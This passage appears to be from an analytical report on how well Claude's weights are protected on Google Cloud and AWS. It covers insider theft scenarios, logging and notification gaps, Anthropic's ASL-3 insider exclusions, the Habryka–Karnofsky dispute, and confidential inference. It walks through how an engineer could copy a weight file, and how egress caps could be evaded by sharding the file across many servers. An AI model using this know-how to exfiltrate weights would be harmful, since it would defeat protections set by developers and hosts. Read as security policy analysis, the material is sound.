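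In the Google-managed service, neither Titan nor encryption at rest stops an engineer with valid permission from stealing the weights. The colleague had the best chance to stop the theft, though a safe proxy with no command for copying weights might also have stopped it. The engineer's last obstacle is getting a terabyte out of Google's network unnoticed.

Google's internal systems should have a record of the request, the approval and probably the copying. The hospital would hear nothing, because the engineer never touched its content. The copying would not appear in the hospital's Access Transparency log, which covers only that content, and it would not be a Data Incident that Google must report to the hospital. If the engineer had instead copied the memory of a running server that held the hospital's prompts, Google would have to notify the hospital about the prompts, but not about the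 weights.

Anthropic would learn of the theft if Google noticed it and told Anthropic. The hosting contract very likely requires Google to report a breach, but that duty begins only when somebody knows about it. Google took more than 19 months to find Linwei Ding's first uploads. As the standard addendum is worded, a notice sent the day after such a discovery would still be on time.

In the Anthropic-managed service, whether a Google engineer could read the weights depends on whose project holds the file. Anthropic says that the model runs on Google Cloud, but doesn't say how the two companies divide the storage. If the file is in a project that Anthropic controls, a Google engineer would need a specific reason to open it, such as a support case. With Access Approval in its strictest mode, Google would have to ask Anthropic first. If Anthropic held the key outside Google and refused requests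 from Google's staff, the engineer would get only encrypted data.

With Google's default settings, Anthropic would get a log entry after the fact, probably too late to stop the copy, but it could ask Google that evening what the engineer was doing. Once Google confirmed a breach, it would owe Anthropic a notice under the addendum, or under whatever the two companies agreed in its place. The hospital would again hear nothing, since it doesn't own the weights.

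None of this helps against an engineer with root access who reads the weights from memory. It also doesn't help if Google keeps the weights file in its own project even for the Anthropic-managed service. A theft would then look much the same to Anthropic as one from the Google-managed service.

Customers can't self-deploy Claude, but a bank, for example, might self-deploy another company's proprietary model. Google says such models run inside the customer's own project. If Google treats the weight file as content in that project, the log entry goes to the bank. The bank may even be asked to approve the access, although the file belongs to the developer and the bank isn't allowed to export it. The developer would learn of the access only if the bank or Google told it. If the file is instead in one of Google's tenant projects, perhaps nobody outside Google would be told.

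### What Amazon has published about Bedrock

AWS sells Claude through a platform called Bedrock, and its documentation briefly describes where it keeps partners' models. In each region where Bedrock is available, the Bedrock team owns and runs a separate AWS account for each model developer. An AWS account is roughly what Google calls a project. After a developer delivers a model, AWS copies it into the corresponding account, which the developer can't access.

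According to AWS's short description, Anthropic's models in Frankfurt are in a different account from Mistral's, so an intruder who got into one wouldn't automatically reach the other. Anthropic also can't enter the account to check on its own weights. AWS wrote the description mainly to assure customers that developers can't see their prompts, and didn't explain in it which members of the Bedrock team may open a weight file, who holds the encryption key, or whether Anthropic is told when someone opens a file. The description is therefore no evidence that AWS guards Claude better than Google does.

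It does show that a cloud company can publish this kind of detail without giving a thief much to use. Google could do the same for Claude in one paragraph stating whose project holds the weights, which team can read them, who controls the key and who receives the access log.

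## What Anthropic has promised about weights held by cloud companies

Anthropic has published more than Google about how it guards Claude's weights. In 2025 it promised a specific security standard and said its cloud partners had to meet that standard too. Its current policy keeps the protections but doesn't mention partners' systems. Anthropic staff and an outside critic have disagreed about whether the 2025 promise covered theft by a cloud company's own people.

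### The ASL-3 standard

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes caused by its models. Version 2.2, from May 14, 2025, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction.

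ASL-3 covered both theft of model weights and misuse by people who send prompts. To meet the theft requirements, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It aimed to stop hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, its own employees, and state programmes that attack widely with known methods. It excluded state programmes that target Anthropic in particular, and about ten other groups with the resources of a state and the skill to exploit unknown software flaws.

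Anthropic promised to guard against "basic" insiders but excluded "sophisticated" ones. A footnote defined sophisticated insiders as those who have access to systems that process the weights or can request it for a limited time. Basic insiders have no such access. The label depends only on access, so a new engineer who could request an hour on a serving machine would count as sophisticated.

Anthropic widened this exclusion eight days before it activated the standard. The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change a minor revision. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a widely shared method of bypassing the safeguards would cause this more easily than a theft would. It therefore concluded that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk.

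The standard also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the same criteria in third-party environments, even if the partner used different safeguards. The standard therefore applied to weights on Google's machines, although Anthropic didn't have to publish the documentation.

### RAND's five levels

Anthropic said that, where appropriate, it would follow guidance including *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. RAND defined five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop.

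| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Days of work and $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Weeks and $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people, several months and $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence services in their ordinary operations | A hundred people, a year and $10 million |
| SL5 | The same services pursuing a top priority | A thousand people, several years and $1 billion |

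Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are levels on different security scales. Both aim to stop organised criminals. RAND also wanted SL3 to reduce the risk from a company's own employees, but ASL-3 doesn't cover theft by the employees with the best opportunity to steal weights, so it is probably somewhat weaker than SL3.

RAND also advised developers to keep all copies of their weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. Selling Claude through three large clouds makes that difficult, since each region that serves a model needs working copies of it.

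### Measures at Anthropic and at its partners

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3 and described its main measures in a report on the activation. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic's earlier plans also included fake weight files that would reveal an intruder who opened them.

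Anthropic considered its limits on outgoing data the most unusual measure. Such limits suit serving machines well because these machines mostly send out text. If a group of chips writes 10,000 tokens per second at about four bytes each, it sends out 40 kilobytes per second. With a cap ten times that high, a thief would still need 29 days to copy out a terabyte.

A thief who controlled a hundred such groups could take a different hundredth of the file from each and finish in about seven hours, so the operator would have to limit the combined total too. A cap is also less useful for the storage system that holds the original file, because that system has to send a terabyte to each new server within minutes.

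Anthropic called these limits preliminary in 2025 and described them as controls on its own internal systems. It covered partners separately in one row of a table, where it wrote that they "must implement equivalent security controls" and listed nine such controls.

| Purpose | What Anthropic describes for itself | What it names for partners |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a second person | Needed for any employee's access to weights | Code review by several people, and access approval for model deployments |
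| Limits on outgoing data | Yes | Not named |
| Secure login | Physical security keys | Multi-factor authentication |
| Blocking unapproved software | Only approved programs on employees' devices | Integrity verification |
| Separation | Divided networks | Logical separation |
| Detection | Central logs, automatic alerts and decoys | Audit logging |
| Insiders | Protection against basic insiders | "Insider threat protections" |

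The partners' list also includes role-based access and penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in. The list isn't exhaustive, so Anthropic's contracts may require more. Google had already described most of these practices in 2024, including code review by a second engineer and temporary access with a colleague's approval. Google may therefore have had to do little new work to meet Anthropic's list, unless it hadn't yet applied its stricter rules to the servers that run Claude.

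Anthropic listed ten controls in its February 2026 Risk Report, and some of them only make sense on its own systems. For example, only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing weights. Google's engineers presumably use Google's laptops, so this can be true of Claude's servers in the Google-managed service only if no Google engineer can log in to them. Another control stops anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside Anthropic's security perimeter. Anthropic can enforce that in its own Google Cloud projects, but probably not in Google's.

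The same report shows that, among the Claude models on Vertex AI, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 needed this protection but Haiku 4.5 did not.

### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) starts from the idea that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. The argument goes as follows:

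1. Anthropic promised to protect the weights from corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at Google, Amazon or Microsoft.
2. The exclusions don't fit these companies. They aren't state programmes, and they wouldn't need a new kind of attack to reach machines they own. If they counted among the excluded groups with state-level resources, so would many other companies, and Anthropic had put the number at about ten.
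3. Claude is available in many cloud regions, so its weights are probably in many ordinary data centres. Anthropic is unlikely to have cameras there, or access records that the owner couldn't falsify.
4. A senior executive could therefore give a team almost unlimited physical access to a machine with the weights on it. The team could alter the access logs, for instance, or have a new copy of the model sent to a different machine.
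5. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights without great difficulty.

Habryka complained that Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver, and he wanted its policy to state its commitments accurately. He didn't find the company's choice especially reckless. He guessed that there was a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

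Some readers thought even 6% was far too high. One replied that stealing the weights would be a felony and that getting caught would hurt Microsoft more than it could gain. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen, whose managers cheated on emissions tests for what he considered a smaller reward. Google's large stake in Anthropic gives it an extra reason not to try. But a low chance of an attempt doesn't answer Habryka's point about the promise, because Anthropic had said it would be protected against such teams, not that they were unlikely to try.

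Another commenter disputed the fifth step, arguing that well-built clouds keep staff out of customers' data even if the staff have physical access to the machines. The commenter cited Amazon's Nitro system, which has no administrator account that can read a customer's memory, and in which NCC Group found no gaps. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating its security.

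Habryka has the stronger argument in this exchange about Claude on Google Cloud. Nitro protects machines that Amazon rents to customers, while Google runs the Google-managed service on its own servers and hasn't said that it prevents its administrators from accessing their memory. NCC Group also accepted that Google as a whole could defeat even the much stricter protections of Private AI Compute. The third step is weaker because Habryka inferred the conditions in the data centres from a list of regions, and Anthropic may have negotiated better conditions.

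### Who counts as an insider

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to everywhere it deploys its models, "and cloud environments are no different". Habryka asked whether this meant even an executive at Google couldn't have the weights extracted. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May 14 change dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, also wrote that the change put Habryka's scenario outside the policy.

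That answer works only if "insiders" includes people at a cloud company. A Google executive with access to Claude's servers would then be a sophisticated insider, and Anthropic never promised to stop one. Habryka took the word to mean Anthropic's employees and, at most, its contractors. Karnofsky thought it natural to include anyone with authorised access and cited a definition from the American cybersecurity agency CISA.

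The policy's wording favours Habryka's reading. Anthropic attached the footnote about insiders to the words "internal employees", and it justified the wider exclusion by saying that few "employees" could steal a model. It dealt with partners in a separate clause. Karnofsky's usage is common among security specialists, but a reader of the policy would have had little reason to assume it.

The footnote is also ambiguous about who has access, because "systems that process model weights" could include everyone who can log in to the machines or repair them. Habryka estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access to the weights. He had understood the footnote to mean permission to use the weights themselves, and couldn't explain why it said "systems".

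Habryka pointed out that this narrower reading undermined Anthropic's defence. Most executives and data-centre managers at Google presumably have no permission to use the weights, so they would not count as sophisticated insiders, and the promise would cover theft by them. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it hard to get the weights out, but wasn't confident.

The two readings matter for a Google engineer who gets temporary permission to read a weight file and then copies it. Anthropic's reading excludes that engineer, in either version. On Habryka's reading, the engineer isn't an insider, but someone acting alone still doesn't clearly belong to any of the groups Anthropic promised to stop. To belong to one, the engineer would have to be working for a rival company or a criminal gang.

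Karnofsky also said that his main concern behind the standard at the time was that terrorists, alone or in small groups, might get a model without safeguards. He didn't think theft by a cloud company would add much to that risk, though he noted that Anthropic would still treat it as a security incident. His account of Anthropic's priorities is sensible, but it doesn't explain why corporate espionage teams were on the list. Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on the protections inside the data centres, which Clinton said he couldn't discuss for any specific partner.

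### The policy in 2026

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security for models that could help amateurs make weapons | Meet the ASL-3 standard | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections |
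| Attackers | Listed in the policy | Described in separate Risk Reports |
| Partners' systems | Document how models there meet the standard | No specific requirement |
| If security falls short | Restrict deployment and further scaling | Report noteworthy changes in a later Risk Report |

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's only security promise at this threshold is to keep "a number of noteworthy security controls" at least as strong as before. The requirement for partners may still apply as one of those controls, since Anthropic had presented it as part of ASL-3. The policy also requires a senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to review major contracts such as deployment partnerships. But anyone trying to hold Anthropic to a standard for Google's machines now has much less text to cite.

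The February Risk Report left the argument about insiders unresolved. Anthropic still counted corporate espionage among the threats that ASL-3 should stop, and it still excluded sophisticated insiders, defining them in nearly the same words as before. Habryka had suggested that Anthropic add an explicit exception for large cloud companies, replace the word "insider", or at least define it clearly. Anthropic adopted none of these suggestions in the report.

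Anthropic has become more open about the limits of its security. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company wrote that neither it nor any other frontier developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. Anthropic expects the problem to get harder, partly because it keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose security is unevenly developed. It didn't name the weaker providers, and it withheld caveats on six of its ten controls without saying which six.

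For stronger models, Anthropic now recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4. The recommendation applies once a model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. It is meant for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow it alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that some recommendations of this kind were unilateral commitments in the old policy.

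At the second threshold, Anthropic makes an exception for companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime, which wouldn't have to treat one another as threats to their weights. If Google and Anthropic both joined such a regime, even the stricter recommendation wouldn't require Anthropic to protect Claude's weights from Google.

### Confidential inference

Anthropic has worked on a technical answer to the problem Habryka described. In June 2025 it published a paper with Pattern Labs, a security company, on confidential inference, which uses confidential computing to prevent cloud administrators from reading a model's weights or prompts while it runs. Anthropic would still have to trust the service that releases the decryption key, the people who build and approve the software that handles the readable weights, and the chip maker, which for TPUs is Google.

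Habryka cited the paper to support his case, because most of the protections it recommended weren't yet standard in data centres. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced that it uses the design to serve Claude on Google Cloud, and none of the ten controls in its February report is confidential computing.

Anthropic's published plans also suggest that broad use of confidential computing is some way off. According to its *Previous goals*, in February 2026 the company considered studying whether it could adopt the technology throughout the development of its models, but chose two other long-range security projects instead.

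One of these projects tested extreme isolation. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes, and it now plans to run models for inference in isolated environments "in the near future". It hasn't said whether it will do this in its partners' data centres. Anthropic set new goals for physical security because it is expanding its own data centres and running more machines without a cloud company's software underneath.

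The other project checks that an answer came from a particular set of weights. This would help Anthropic detect tampering with a model, but it wouldn't stop a thief from running an exact copy elsewhere.

### Google's Frontier Safety Framework

Google's Frontier Safety Framework is comparable to Anthropic's policy. The September 2025 version defines dangerous capabilities and recommends a minimum security level for each, based on RAND's scale. It recommends SL2 for a model that could greatly help people with few resources make weapons of mass destruction, and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research.

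Google offers these levels as minimums for the whole field, so in principle they suit a model like Claude. But Google tests its own models to decide how to protect them, and the framework doesn't describe testing partners' models or set a level for weights that Google hosts for others. Anthropic therefore has no promise in the framework that Google will protect Claude even as well as an equally capable Gemini.

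Giving Claude's weights the same protection as Gemini's might not be enough, either. For models that help amateurs make weapons, Google's minimum is SL2, which is meant to stop professionals looking for an easy target. Anthropic's ASL-3 is also meant to stop organised cybercrime. If Google met only its own minimum for such a model, Anthropic would need stricter terms in the hosting contract to keep its promise.
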